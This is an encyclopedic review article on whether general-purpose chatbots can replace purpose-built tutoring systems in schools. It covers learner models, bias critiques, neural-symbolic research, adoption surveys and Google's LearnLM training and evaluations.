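# General-purpose language models, purpose-built educational AI, and company-driven adoption in schools

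## What schools mean by educational AI

Artificial intelligence in education covers software that uses AI techniques to teach, to assess students or to help with the work around teaching. The field goes back to the 1970s and for most of its history consisted of programs that researchers wrote for one subject at a time, such as algebra or medical diagnosis. Since late 2022, many schools have used the phrase to mean chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which technology companies built for general use. Hooshyar, Šír and colleagues (2025), in *Towards responsible AI for education*, object to the growing habit of equating the whole field with "domain-agnostic, company-driven large language models". Much of the dispute is about what each kind of software does with a student's work.

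### How a chatbot produces an answer

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that engineers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. During training, the program compares each prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that word more likely. Companies then train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing it.

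To answer, the software splits the text so far into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network computes a probability for every token that could follow. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again for the next token. Many recent models produce a long stretch of working before the final answer, which has made them much better at mathematics.

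This procedure has consequences for teaching. The same question can get different answers on different occasions, which Hooshyar and colleagues list among the reasons for distrust. Whatever the network has absorbed about algebra, or about how children learn it, consists of statistical patterns spread across all those numbers, so there is no list of rules for a teacher to correct. Information about a particular student can influence the answer only if it is in the text the model receives: the question, the earlier messages, the company's standing instructions, and any notes the software carries over from previous chats.

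ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all run on general-purpose models, meaning large language models built for any task and not designed for teaching.

### The four parts of a tutoring system

An intelligent tutoring system is software that sets problems, checks each step and chooses help using explicit models of the subject and the student. Researchers usually describe it as having four parts.

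The subject model contains the concepts, rules and strategies of the topic. For algebra, these include rules such as "multiply every term inside the bracket", and often the faulty rules that students tend to follow. Some tutors instead check the student's work against constraints, which are conditions that any correct solution must satisfy.

The learner model builds on the subject model. It is an estimate of what one student knows, typically stored as one probability for each skill. After each answer, the program updates the estimate from the student's sequence of answers, using statistical methods called knowledge tracing.

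The teaching rules use both models to determine what the student gets next, such as a hint, an easier problem, or more practice on the same skill. A common rule keeps a student on a skill until the estimated probability of mastery reaches 95%. The interface, which is the part the student sees, gives each line of working its own box so that the program can check the student's reasoning. The algebra tutors that John Anderson's group developed at Carnegie Mellon University also showed students a "skillometer", a chart of their estimated progress on each skill.

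### One wrong line of algebra

Take the equation 3(2x + 4) − 2 = 16, whose solution is x = 1. A student writes as the next line

6x + 4 − 2 = 16

and has multiplied the 3 into the 2x but not into the 4. If nobody steps in, the student will arrive at 6x = 14 and x = 7/3.

A tutoring system compares the student's new line with the lines that its subject model allows at this point. Multiplying out correctly gives 6x + 12 − 2 = 16. Adding 2 to both sides first gives 3(2x + 4) = 18, and a well-made tutor accepts that too. The student's line matches neither, but it does match the result of a faulty rule, "multiply only the first term in the bracket", which the designers included because so many students follow it. The program can therefore mark the line wrong and label the error.

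The system then updates its record of the student, lowering its estimate for the skill "multiply out a bracket", perhaps from 0.60 to 0.25 (the figures are illustrative). It leaves the estimates for collecting like terms and dividing both sides unchanged, since the student has not yet attempted either. The teaching rules then select a hint, such as a reminder that the 3 multiplies everything in the bracket, followed by the question "What is 3 times 4?" Once the student has corrected the line and finished the problem, the system sets more problems with brackets, such as 2(5x + 3) = 26, until the estimate recovers. The main reason for keeping the record is that four such errors in ten problems can distinguish a misunderstanding from a lapse of attention, which a single error cannot.

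A chatbot treats the same line as text to continue. If the student types only "6x + 4 − 2 = 16, what next?", the message doesn't show that the original equation had a bracket, so the chatbot will probably give a correct solution to the wrong equation. If the student also pastes in the original equation, a current model will very probably spot the missing 12 and explain it, often more fluently than the tutor's prepared hint. It may also carry on to x = 1, finishing the exercise for the student, unless its instructions discourage this.

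The chatbot has an advantage here because the student can ask why the 3 has to multiply the 4 as well, in any wording and in many languages, and get a reply to that question. A classic tutor can respond only to what its designers foresaw, and it does little more than mark the line wrong when an error falls outside its rules. But the chatbot doesn't record the mistake under a skill such as "multiply out a bracket". The mistake stays in the transcript as text. Some chatbots keep notes between conversations, but these are usually sentences about the user rather than estimates that a fixed rule updates. How well a model can work out what a student knows from such text is a disputed empirical question.

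### From bare chatbot to classic tutor

Most products fall between these extremes. The repackaged general model is the closest to the bare chatbot. It is an education product that mainly passes the user's words to a general-purpose model with added instructions. For example, when a teacher presses a button marked "quiz", the product sends the model a hidden paragraph of instructions to write ten multiple-choice questions at a given reading level.

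A pedagogically tuned model is a general-purpose model that developers have trained further, or given standing instructions, to behave like a tutor, for example by asking for the student's own attempt before explaining anything. Given the algebra line above, it would ideally ask about the bracket and hold back the solution. It would still have no learner model unless someone had built one alongside it.

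A hybrid system keeps the explicit subject and learner models and uses a language model for the conversation. The rules would check the line 6x + 4 − 2 = 16 and update the learner model, while the language model would phrase the hint and respond when the student asks why. The classic tutoring system, at the far end of the range, has no language model.

Purpose-built educational AI means a system designed for teaching or assessment, whether or not it contains a language model. Hybrids and classic tutors qualify. A tuned model is harder to classify because its behaviour was designed for teaching but the general model underneath was not. Many products sold as "educational AI" are built this way. Khan Academy, a non-profit, launched its tutor Khanmigo in 2023 using OpenAI's GPT-4, which also powered the paid version of ChatGPT at the time. A school learns little about a product from the label.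 It would learn more by finding out what the product stores after a wrong answer and what it does differently the next day.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries that runs large international surveys of education, sorts the tools another way. *Exploring Effective Uses of Generative AI in Education* (Schleicher, 2026) groups them both by whether they are general-purpose or educational and by whether they are generative or non-generative. Generative AI creates new text, images or other output, while non-generative AI mostly predicts or classifies.

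| | General-purpose | Educational |
|---|---|---|
| Generative | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini | Khanmigo, Socratic Playground |
| Non-generative (predictive) | Translation software, speech-to-text and text-to-speech | Intelligent tutoring systems, early-warning systems |

Early-warning systems flag students who seem likely to fail or drop out. The grid shows that AI in schools predates ChatGPT, but some tools don't fit neatly into one box. Translation software fits poorly in the lower row because it also produces new text. The OECD's own *Digital Education Outlook* (2026) describes intelligent tutoring systems "powered by GenAI", which belong in both boxes of the right-hand column. More importantly for the dispute, the grid doesn't distinguish tools that have a learner model from those that don't, so a chatbot with a page of tutoring instructions and a hybrid that tracks forty algebra skills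 would both count as educational and generative.

### From rules to data to chatbots

Teaching machines came before computers. In 1924, Sidney Pressey of Ohio State University built a device resembling a typewriter that presented questions to students and counted their correct answers, but it could not adapt to individual students. Around 1970, Jaime Carbonell introduced the idea that a computer might act as a teacher and not just display pages.

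Hooshyar and colleagues describe the history since then as a series of bottlenecks, each of which the next technique removed. From the 1960s to the late 1980s, the leading approach was the expert system, a collection of IF/THEN rules taken from human specialists. GUIDON (1979) used such rules to guide students through cases. The LISP Tutor (1983), which taught a programming language, spotted errors while students worked, and they finished the exercises sooner and scored better on tests. Anyone could follow how such a program reached its conclusions, and a designer could change one rule without touching the rest. But these systems took a lot of labour, because someone had to extract every rule from an expert, write it down and maintain it.

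Machine learning, which gained ground in the late 1980s and the 1990s, found relationships in data instead. Researchers soon applied it to student modelling, but people still had to decide what to measure. Hooshyar's StudModel (2022), for example, predicts a student's risk of failing from how much of the course material the student has opened, how engaged the student has been and how the assessments have gone. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, automated much of the choice of what to measure. From 2015 researchers used such networks for knowledge tracing and often got better predictions, but the reasons behind the estimates are hard to identify.

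Large language models removed the need to build separate software for each subject. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, a free tool could respond to homework in almost any school subject, though no teacher or researcher had written rules for it. Over these fifty years, covering a new topic took steadily less work, but it became harder for a teacher to find out why the software had responded as it did. The older kinds, rule-based tutors and statistical knowledge tracing, remain in use.

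### Who uses what

In a 2024 OECD survey, 37% of lower secondary teachers had used AI for their job, though figures on use go out of date quickly. In Schleicher's breakdown by country, use was highest in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore and lowest in Japan and France. The share of a country's teachers who had received professional learning in AI statistically accounts for about 70% of the variation in use between countries. This correlation does not show whether training leads to use or interest in AI leads to both.

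Later national surveys give higher numbers. Education Week (2026) reports that the share of US teachers using AI at least a little rose from 34% in December 2023 to 61% in July 2025. Growth then seems to have stopped. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026), published by the polling company Gallup, reports that 59% of American school educators used AI tools last year. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) also found that use held steady over the past twelve months.

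Britain shows no such pause yet. In a YouGov poll of 1,033 teachers there in June 2026, 80% used AI, and weekly use had doubled in a year from 26% to 52%, according to Bett Brasil. The education-technology trade show Bett and the computer maker Lenovo commissioned the poll, and both have an interest in high numbers. Teacher Tapp, which surveys teachers in England through a daily app, found a similar level of use in November and December 2025. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* reports that a majority of teachers in those polls used AI weekly and 12% had never used it. The two sets of results differ widely on marking, with 46% of AI users in the Teacher Tapp sample having used it for this purpose and only 8% in YouGov's, so the detailed figures need some caution.

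Wespieser also reports that teachers use AI mostly for preparation and paperwork. Among users, 54% had planned lessons with it and 11% had used it while teaching one. Among teachers who don't use AI, 46% worry that pupils will rely on it too much, letting it do the thinking that an exercise is meant to train. Most teachers, even those who use AI often, depend on general-purpose tools. According to Wespieser, this is because the tools are easy to access, suit many tasks, and often come inside Microsoft or Google software that the school already has, so it doesn't have to approve a separate purchase.

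Students use AI at least as much. For PISA 2025, its survey of 15-year-olds, the OECD tested and questioned more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46% of students in member countries use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the same results, reports that about one in five use AI for schoolwork almost daily, while 14% never or almost never do. In the United States, the share of students from middle school to college who use AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December. These figures come from Schwartz and Diliberti's *More Students Use AI for Homework* (2026), a study for the research institute RAND, as reported in eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026).

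Few surveys record which tools students choose. For Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), NORC at the University of Chicago surveyed 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2026. Seven in ten used AI for schoolwork. Of those, 68% named multi-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, and 14% named tutors such as Khanmigo. Respondents could pick several tools, and some of the tutors run on general models, so the reach of general models is probably wider than 68%. Schools have limited control over which tools students use. Of the teenagers who used AI for schoolwork, 44% had run into a block on a school network or device, and 59% of that group had switched to their own device.

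Neither a tool's popularity nor a simple comparison of users with non-users shows whether it helps students learn more. In PISA 2025, students who did not use AI for tasks such as summarising or drafting scored about 20 points higher in science than those who did. The OECD cautions that the gap may reflect who takes up AI and how they use it. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning students, classes or schools to a tool by chance, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the tool. They usually report that difference as an effect size, which is the gap between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. PISA scores have a standard deviation of roughly 100 points, so a 20-point gap corresponds to an effect size of about 0.2. With a gap of that size, the average student in the higher-scoring group does better than about 58% of the other group.

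## The case that a general model cannot replace a purpose-built tutor

Many of the researchers who object to general models in schools build learner models themselves. The main statement of their case is a 2025 paper by Hooshyar and colleagues, which lists nine problems they think their field avoids discussing. The first is treating "educational AI" as another name for company-built language models. The other eight mostly concern the predictive software that education researchers write. They say this software leaves out motivation and emotion and makes little use of what teachers know. It often ignores the order in which a student did things, and researchers then evaluate it with measures that ignore order too. They also criticize unreliable explanations, careless corrections to unbalanced data, methods adopted without comparison, and advice that fits the average student rather than individual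 students. Most of the paper's criticism is therefore of purpose-built AI, which limits how far it can support a case against chatbots.

The authors do not set out that case as a formal argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. The families of AI have different purposes and weaknesses, so success at one job does not show that a tool suits another.
2. A large language model learns patterns in text, not how students learn.
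3. It has no means of separating facts from stereotypes.
4. Nobody can inspect the reasoning behind its answers.
5. Teachers have no part in its design.
6. Education is a high-risk field, where biased or unexplained decisions can do students lasting harm.

Education therefore needs models of its own, which developers design for teaching and build with teachers.

*Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that "responsible use presupposes responsible development". A school can tell students to check a chatbot's answers, but on this view no rule about use can repair a fault in how a company trained the model. The paper denies only that a language model can tutor on its own. It accepts language models as one part of a tutoring system, provided that a separate learner model tracks what the student knows.

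### What counts as educational AI

Hooshyar and colleagues searched Web of Science, a database of academic papers, to show how far research on AI in education has shifted to language models. A search for "education" together with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" found 17,088 articles, including 6,772 from 2024. A search for "education" together with terms such as "large language model", "generative AI" and "ChatGPT" found 4,551 articles, including 3,009 from 2024. The second search found about 44% as many articles as the first for 2024, and about 15% as many for all other years combined.

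The paper describes these findings as preliminary and says that firm conclusions would require more rigorous screening of the search results. The two searches used different terms, so the first may have missed some papers found by the second. The first probably also included papers on training doctors or on teaching students about AI. More importantly, the counts show only what researchers study. Researchers can write about ChatGPT in schools without believing that it is the only kind of educational AI, and more than half of the 2024 papers were apparently about other things. The paper cites better evidence of the confusion in three reviews of AI in education. Two left out expert systems, and the third covered only machine learning. One of these reviews dates from 2020, so the confusion predates ChatGPT.

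The claim that different kinds of AI suit different jobs is conceptual and hard to dispute. The paper contrasts a tool for raising students' interest with one for personalising what each student is taught, which has to meet much stricter standards of fairness and explanation. But this doesn't rule out general models for either job. Companies don't train these models for a particular job, so only testing them on each job can show whether they do it well enough.

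### What a model can learn from text

The second premise is accurate as a description of training. In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, Resnik (2024) describes the goal of training as matching the statistics of human writing as closely as possible, and that goal makes no reference to students.

Yet Resnik also argues that a model which predicts human text this well must have captured much of what lies behind the text, including grammar, everyday physics and prejudice. If a model picks up prejudice from text, it presumably also picks up knowledge of teaching, including much about the mistakes students make with brackets, because teachers have written about those at length.

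Training on general text can't teach a model about a particular student. In a December 2025 comparison, Hooshyar and colleagues found that a language model predicted students' next answers less well than a knowledge-tracing program did.

Purpose-built tutors also have gaps. Hooshyar and colleagues acknowledge that the leading methods of knowledge tracing rely on the sequence of questions and answers, as if knowledge grew independently of motivation, emotion and the student's own planning. A student who types "I give up" gives a chatbot information that a program using these methods never receives, though the chatbot may not use it well.

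### A definition, a fact and a stereotype

The argument about bias comes from Resnik, who uses the word "nurse" as an example. A nurse is by definition a healthcare worker. Nurses also tend to wear blue at work, which just happens to be true, and nobody minds if a computer relies on it. Nurses are also statistically likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. But a party guest who assumed a woman was a nurse because she wore a dress would be behaving badly, even if the odds favoured the guess.

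Hooshyar and colleagues apply the example to mathematics. A model might learn that algebra is a fundamental branch of mathematics (a definition), that students often struggle with word problems (a neutral fact), and that boys are more likely to excel in advanced courses (a bias). It learns all three the same way, by predicting words that tend to occur together, and nothing marks the bias as something a tutor must not act on. A tutor built on this model might then suggest easier problems to girls, or encourage them less when the work gets hard.

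Resnik's sentence about dresses is true, but it is unacceptable because of a moral judgement about how people may use it. The difficulty therefore isn't quite one of separating facts from falsehoods, and a model with perfect knowledge of the facts would still need another source for that judgement.

Companies try to supply it through later training on people's ratings. Resnik argues that this falls short, partly because raters have their own biases and norms change. The training also penalizes moving too far from the original model, because otherwise the model can drift into gibberish that happens to score well. Developers who push hard against a bias therefore risk damaging what makes the model useful.

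A bias is also spread across many of a model's associations. "Les Misérables" and "Thermopylae" rarely appear together in print, but both appear near "outnumbered", and a language model can connect them through that word. Similarly, a model could still associate girls with easier problems through indirect links after developers had removed the obvious one. Resnik cites Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that models described African Americans favourably when asked directly but still showed prejudice against their dialect.

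The strong form of the claim is that no current language model can draw the distinction. This is a conceptual claim, and Resnik acknowledges that the paper doesn't prove it. The most obvious counter-evidence is that a current model will readily explain why the sentence about boys is a stereotype. Resnik rejects this evidence, arguing that a bias can remain underneath correct answers. That is a fair warning, though it makes the strong claim very hard to refute. The claim also depends on assumptions that Resnik accepts may change, such as training on a huge and largely unselected body of text.

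A weaker claim, that models treat students differently when they should not, is measurable. Resnik's definition of harmful bias suggests how. It compares the probabilities of the model's possible outputs (o) given everything it takes from the input with the probabilities after someone has removed the information it ought not to use, such as the student's sex:

D( P(o | full input) ‖ P(o | input without that information) )

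D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero if the information makes no difference. Resnik uses its inverse as the score, which looks like a slip, because the score would then be highest for a model that ignored the student's sex. In a classroom version, a researcher would submit the same algebra under a girl's name and a boy's name and compare the feedback.

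Hooshyar and colleagues report that experiments have found gender bias in feedback of this kind. Resnik, however, had trouble finding any systematic study of harm to real users, because nearly all the evidence came from artificial tests.

If Resnik is right, the argument also counts against the hybrid tutors that its supporters in education recommend. A hybrid still uses a language model to phrase the hints and encouragement, which is where a girl would encounter the stereotype. A separate learner model could keep the choice of problems fair, but it wouldn't change the tone of the hints and encouragement.

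### Inspection, teachers and risk

Hooshyar and colleagues warn against mistaking a chatbot's explanation of its answer for an account of how it reached that answer. The explanation is also generated text, and the network contains far too many numbers for anyone to trace the actual process by reading them.

Knowledge-tracing researchers acknowledge that their neural networks are opaque too, and many present a coloured chart of a network's estimates as though it explained them. Some use add-on programs such as SHAP and LIME, which approximate a network's behaviour to show which inputs mattered. Hooshyar and Yang (2024) compared these programs' explanations with rules taken from inside a network and found that the programs often credited the wrong inputs. Researchers can therefore test whether an explanation is faithful to the network, and some purpose-built tools fail that test.

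How much a teacher can inspect depends more on a tool's technique than on whether it was made for education. Rule-based tutors and Bayesian knowledge tracing are both open to inspection. Bayesian knowledge tracing is an older statistical method that describes each skill with four numbers: the chance that the student knew it at the start, the chance of learning it at each attempt, the chance of a lucky guess and the chance of a slip. Neural networks are not open to inspection, whether a company trained them on the web or a university trained them on school exercises.

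Training on educational data does not guarantee sound estimates of what students know. Cui and colleagues (2024), whom Hooshyar and colleagues cite, retested three knowledge-tracing models on data with an even balance of right and wrong answers. The models performed substantially worse because they had relied heavily on how often students in general got each question right.

The premise about teachers concerns how developers work, which anyone can check and developers could change. The complaint is again about machine learning in education generally. Such programs have no obvious place to enter what a teacher knows about, say, how anxiety affects test answers. In one respect, teachers can influence a general model more easily, because they can give it instructions in ordinary language, although it may not follow them.

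The claim that education is high-risk rests partly on a legal classification in the European Union's AI Act and partly on a value judgement. The paper's main example of harm is the algorithm that estimated A-level grades in 2020, after the government cancelled the exams, which many students in England take at 18, because of the pandemic. The estimates were biased against certain students and schools. This supports the call for careful design, but England's exam regulator had designed the algorithm specifically for grading, and it contained no language model, so the episode is poor evidence that models built for education are safer than general ones.

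### Building expert knowledge into a network

Hooshyar and colleagues propose neural-symbolic AI as the remedy. It combines a neural network with explicit rules from experts, which developers can build into the network's inputs, its structure or the penalties for errors during training. The researchers aim to keep the predictive power of neural networks while letting teachers add what they know and see how the program used it.

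Hooshyar, Azevedo and Yang (2023), in *Augmenting deep neural networks with symbolic knowledge*, used AutoThinking, a game that teaches programming concepts. The player arranges icons for steps, loops and conditions to guide a mouse through a maze, collect cheese and avoid cats. Using records of 427 players in five countries, the researchers first trained an ordinary neural network to predict whether a player's final score would be high or low. Its predictions depended mainly on how much cheese the player had collected and not at all on the player's use of loops. But a player can collect plenty of cheese by lining up arrows, without understanding programming.

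The researchers then wrote down how experts think about skill in the game:

- A good final score depends on programming concepts and programming skills.
- Concepts depend on the use of conditions and loops.
- Skills depend on debugging, simulating a solution and using functions.

The network had one unit for "concepts" and another for "skills". Each started with strong connections to the inputs named in the rules and almost no connection to the others. Ordinary training then adjusted all the connections to fit the data.

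Accuracy on new players rose from 83.5% to 84.7%. These percentages fit a test group of 85 players, which would mean the rules produced one more correct prediction. The final score also rises with cheese, so predicting it accurately is a weak test of whether the program now measures skill. The experiment is stronger evidence that a purpose-built network can learn the wrong pattern from its data, and that experts can inspect a neural-symbolic one to see which concepts a prediction rests on.

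A more recent experiment is closer to tutoring. In *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing*, Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 21,471 exercise results from 167 sixth-grade pupils on an Estonian learning platform. They added two teaching rules to a knowledge-tracing network. Two right answers in a row counted as evidence that the pupil had mastered a skill, and three wrong answers as evidence against it. The network learned from the data how much weight to give each rule.

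The researchers scored their models by AUC, the probability that a model rates success as more likely on an exercise that a pupil got right than on one that a pupil got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The model with rules reached 0.90, while an ordinary network never exceeded 0.80. The rules helped most where data were scarce. With a tenth of the training data and pupils' full histories, the model still scored 0.88. It also moved its estimates in the wrong direction less often, for instance by raising them after a wrong answer, but still did so in 36% to 41% of updates, compared with 44% to 46% for the ordinary network.

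It is not clear how much of the improvement came from the teaching rules, because the new model also kept a running summary of each pupil's earlier work on the same exercise or skill. The comparison models seem to have lacked this summary, and the paper's analysis shows that the new model relied on it most. The final test covered only 30 pupils, and the paper notes that the study used a single dataset and did not compare the new model with the best recent methods.

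They also state that their rules contain nothing about fairness, so they did not test the suggestion that neural-symbolic methods would protect girls from a stereotype about mathematics.

The evidence on motivation is somewhat better. Hooshyar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a diagram in which a student's performance depends on thinking skills, self-monitoring, emotion and motivation. The program infers motivation from forum chat and time spent watching learning materials. Hooshyar, Azevedo and Yang had earlier presented a very similar diagram as a hypothetical example. An expert rule that links viewing time to motivation can be wrong, since a student may watch a video for a long time out of confusion. But the group has used real data on Estonian pupils' motivation and study habits to predict their results in a national mathematics exam. The neural-symbolic model identified low performers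 better than the alternatives did when the data contained few of them.

Most of this evidence comes from researchers who developed the method they recommend. Neither the game experiment nor the knowledge-tracing experiment included a language model or measured whether students learned more. Both compared one purpose-built network with another, so their results are more useful for deciding how to build learner models than for deciding whether a school should choose one over a chatbot.

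## The case for using general models in schools

The first argument for general models is that purpose-built tutors take a lot of labour to build. *Developing Models of Procedural Skills using an AI-assisted Text-to-Model Approach* (2026) reports Murray's estimate that a tutor which checks each step takes 200 to 300 hours of expert work for every hour of instruction. At that rate, thirty hours of lessons would take one person three to five years. *TutorGym* (Weitekamp, 2025) explains that designers typically begin by studying what experts know and what students misunderstand. They then spend most of the time writing the rules of the subject model. Later authoring tools cut the work to 50 to 100 hours for each hour of instruction, but subject experts still struggled to turn what they do into rules that a program can run.

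*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of 88 studies, concludes that language models remove most of this cost, because developers can get fluent tutoring in many subjects by giving a model written instructions or light further training. According to the review, the hard part is now deciding what the tutor should infer about the student, how it should act on those inferences, and what counts as evidence of learning.

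This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of general models, because developers write a classic tutor's rules only once. If an expert's time costs $100 an hour, the 250 hours needed for one hour of instruction cost $25,000. That is 25 cents per student for 100,000 algebra students, but $50 per student for 500 students of a minority language. General models therefore have their biggest advantage in subjects and languages that few students take. Language models can also make classic tutors cheaper by drafting the rules from ordinary text for experts to check.

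### Breadth, price and access

One general model can tutor students and also do many of the other jobs around a lesson. Google's LearnLM team, which adapts the company's Gemini models for teaching, tested several of these jobs in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote texts for a chosen reading level and missed it by one school grade on average. It also marked written answers from schools in Ghana against the official marking guides with 84.1% accuracy. Software built to tutor algebra can't do either task. Google has since released stronger models.

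Some students also find it easier to ask a chatbot for help than a person. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024) describes workshops in Britain with 60 learners, most of them at university, and 34 educators. The learners felt more comfortable asking an AI tutor for clarification than a human one because they were less afraid of being judged. The educators were more sceptical and worried about invented facts, cheating and "wall-of-text" answers.

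*StudentBench* (2026) gives the most detailed prices. It compared 12 AI tutors with human tutoring for the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools, and found equivalent gains. The AI tutors' average computing costs ranged from $0.067 to $21.24 a session, or from about $2 to more than $600 for a class of thirty. The market rate for a human tutor was $75 an hour. Students learned more on average and got faster replies with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with the most expensive model, GPT-5.5 Pro.

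Those figures leave out devices, technical support and the teacher's time, and people preparing for the GRE are adults who want to study. *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (2026) notes that a review of 118 papers named cost and scale as obstacles to adoption, but that none of the work reviewed measured the cost per student or the wait for a reply when a whole class uses the system at once. General models are probably cheap enough for most schools, though there is little published evidence for classrooms.

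The argument from access is harder to answer. Many students who might use a chatbot have no human tutor and no well-made tutoring system, so the fair comparison for them is with no tutor at all. Jurenka and colleagues cite estimates that, even before the pandemic, 53% of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries were in "learning poverty", unable to read and understand a simple text. In the United States, 40% of school district leaders called their teacher shortages severe or very severe. Access to a chatbot only helps if students learn from it. Google and the organisation Fab AI report in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) that a randomised trial in Sierra Leone found a gain of 0.258 standard deviations in mathematics.

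Students also use chatbots whether or not their school approves, so some argue that schools do better to offer a version that asks students to try the work themselves. This is a good reason to add teaching behaviour to chatbots, but a weaker reason to prefer chatbots to purpose-built tutors. The argument also depends on students choosing the version that makes them work.

Specialised systems can also fall behind as general models improve. Jurenka and colleagues trained an experimental tutor from PaLM 2, an older Google model, and it far outperformed PaLM 2 on many of their measures. When they applied much the same training to the newer Gemini 1.0, the resulting tutor had a much smaller advantage over plain Gemini with good instructions. Gemini apparently already had much of the ability that the teaching data had added to PaLM 2. But rapid improvement also has a drawback for schools, because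 companies have often replaced a model by the time researchers publish a trial of it.

### Standing instructions

By default, a chatbot will do a student's exercise for them. *Facing a backlash to AI in schools, Google promises changes* (Meltzer, 2026) quotes Kevin McKee, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, as saying that the company trains its models to "do the work for the user", whereas students have to do the work themselves to learn.

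The quickest remedy is for the developer to place standing instructions before the student's first message, which leaves the numbers inside the network unchanged. The developer might tell the model to ask one question at a time and to withhold the answer. Companies train their models to prioritize these instructions over anything the student types later. In the earlier algebra example, an instruction not to reveal the solution would make the model much more likely to reply to the line 6x + 4 − 2 = 16 with a question about the bracket.

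OpenAI built ChatGPT's study mode by giving the model written instructions. In *Introducing study mode* (2025), OpenAI says it wrote them with teachers, scientists and experts in teaching. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) got ChatGPT to reveal what appears to be the full text, and reports that several different attempts produced the same result. OpenAI chose instructions because it could revise them quickly after hearing from students, though it accepted that this would cause "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations". It planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

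Jurenka and colleagues had already run into these limits. Instructions worked for simple matters, such as asking for a student's grade and choosing suitable vocabulary. But the researchers found most teaching too subtle to write down, and the models did not follow the instructions consistently because their earlier training favored other behavior. The researchers compare a chatbot given instructions to the old expert systems, since both depend on what people can put into words about good teaching.

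### Training on tutoring examples

Google therefore turned to further training. To make LearnLM-Tutor, the first version, Jurenka and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 to imitate example conversations. Good examples were scarce, so they made five sets of their own:

- **Recorded chats** between learners and human tutors, whom the team paid for their time.
- **Role-play** in which a language model played both tutor and student. The software told the "tutor" what the "student" was doing, such as making a deliberate mistake.
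- **Converted word problems**, which the team made by turning published step-by-step solutions into dialogues.
- **Model conversations** that teachers wrote, with some help from AI, to show all the behaviour the team wanted.
- **Safety examples** specific to teaching.

The final version left out the recorded chats, which wandered off the subject and varied in quality, and gave extra weight to the teachers' conversations. The teachers' examples were most useful for style, such as when to pause or encourage, while the more artificial examples did more to train the model to identify and correct mistakes. A language model had therefore invented most of the mistakes used to train LearnLM-Tutor, which lends some support to the critics' complaint that such models do not learn from real students.

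Google's LearnLM team changed the method for the second version, which it describes in *LearnLM* (2024). The training had three stages:

1. The model learned to imitate tutoring conversations, each of which began with a different instruction describing the teaching in that conversation.
2. Raters judged how closely the model's replies followed such instructions, and the team trained a second model to predict their judgements.
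3. The tutor model produced new replies, the second model scored them, and the training made high-scoring replies more likely.

The third stage worked much better than imitation alone, because the ratings captured small differences in how a tutor might follow an instruction over a long conversation. The team mixed this material into Gemini's ordinary later training so the model would keep its other abilities.

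The instructions in the first stage matter most for the dispute. Schools and software developers had told Google that good tutoring varies too much by age, subject and culture for one definition, so the team trained the model to follow whatever description of teaching it was given. As a result, LearnLM follows instructions such as "do not give away the answer" better than its predecessor does. Someone still has to write a good instruction, and without one the model may well answer like an ordinary assistant.

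### How teachers rated it

In the main evaluation of LearnLM, experts played the part of students, and no real students took part. The team wrote 49 scenarios, each with a subject, a learning goal and a type of learner. Experts with advanced degrees and at least two years of tutoring experience played the learner with two unnamed models in turn. Other experts then read the conversations and rated their preference between the two tutors on a seven-point scale. The paper gives the number of role-players as both 168 and 186, and the number of judges as both 228 and 248. The two groups produced 2,360 conversations and 10,192 assessments.

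The judges preferred LearnLM by 31% over GPT-4o, 11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro. These percentages measure the average strength of the preference, not the share of judges who held it. The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most informative because LearnLM was that model plus the teaching data. It suggests that the data led to a modest improvement. The experts who had played the learners showed no substantial preference between LearnLM and either Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude. Some found LearnLM patronising, or too reluctant to help when a student clearly needed an answer.

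The 2025 arena, which tested Gemini 2.5 Pro after Google had built LearnLM's abilities into it, produced a similar split. In it, 189 educators played students and 206 experts served as judges. Leaving out ties, the judges preferred Gemini in 73.2% of all match-ups and in 61% of those against ChatGPT-4o. But the educators rated Gemini and ChatGPT-4o equally for helping them reach their goals. One wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but also called it a bad tutor. Experts and students may want different things from a tutor, and students usually choose their own tools outside lessons.

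Google designed the scenarios, the marking scheme and the winning model, though the judges did not know which model they were rating. The ratings are decent evidence that Google's training makes a chatbot behave more like a tutor. They cannot show how it compares with a classic or hybrid tutoring system, because every competitor was also a general model, with or without tuning. The LearnLM team acknowledged in 2024 that it was unclear how well high ratings translate into learning. Later trials, including one in British schools, have measured learning directly.

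### Course material and tutor modes

Developers can use retrieval to give a model information about what a particular class has covered, which instructions and further training do not provide. The software searches course material for passages related to the student's question and adds them to the model's prompt. Jurenka and colleagues describe ShiffBot, an experiment built around the lessons of Daniel Shiffman, who teaches programming at New York University. ShiffBot retrieved the relevant parts of Shiffman's video lectures and referred students to them instead of answering from Gemini's general knowledge.

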